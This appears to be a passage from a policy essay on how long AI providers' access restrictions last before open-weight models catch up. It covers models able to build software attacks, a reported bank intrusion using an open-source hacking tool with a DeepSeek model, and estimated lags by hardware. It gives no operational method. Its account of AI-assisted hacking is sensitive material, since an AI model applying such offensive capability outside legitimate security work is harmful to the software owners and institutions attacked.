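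Finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software is different because it takes something close to the best models available. Providers forbid it except for legitimate security work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself from start to finish. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By late September Fasano and colleagues judged that Zhipu's downloadable GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, though Epoch scored it slightly lower, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. The restriction had given defenders a head start of about five months.

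Less sophisticated attackers may not have to wait for stronger models. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House chairs cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, which was not the strongest open-weight model for the job.

### How long control lasts

The lags suggest roughly when each kind of gatekeeper loses its hold over a new ability.

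| Where the ability runs | Months after the best hosted model has it | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own servers | 0 | The maker |
| Open weights on many graphics cards | 3 to 7 | Hosting companies, for users who rent |
| One gaming card | 6 to 12, perhaps longer | Nobody, once the user has the file |

At these rates, an ability that first appears in a hosted model in December 2026 would be downloadable between March and July 2027 and would run on a home computer by the end of that year. The last row is the least certain, because Epoch's estimate dates from 2025 and its researchers warned that developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Smaller open models also trailed by more in Mozilla's figures for September 2026. On one index, the best open model was three points behind the leader, the best that fits on a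 single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single card was 23 points behind.

Companies could also release fewer new open models, or none. According to the House chairs, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and losses may push companies to charge for theirs. Fewer open releases would lengthen the lag before open models gain new abilities, but would not affect the copies people already have.

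So a ban that depends on controlling access has between several months and about a year before determined users no longer need the provider, and for many of today's banned uses that period has already passed. Most casual users, though, will not install a model to make one cruel joke. They will keep using whatever is already on their phones, so providers and app stores will still matter long after the model's files are public.

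The value of a few months' lead depends on what others do with the time. South Korea's ban on sex tests was 27 years old when the sex ratio among third children reached its normal range, and no AI company's lead will last that long. Five months is much more useful to software owners, who can repair flaws and so make older hacking models less dangerous, but a model that undresses people in photographs does not become less harmful with age.
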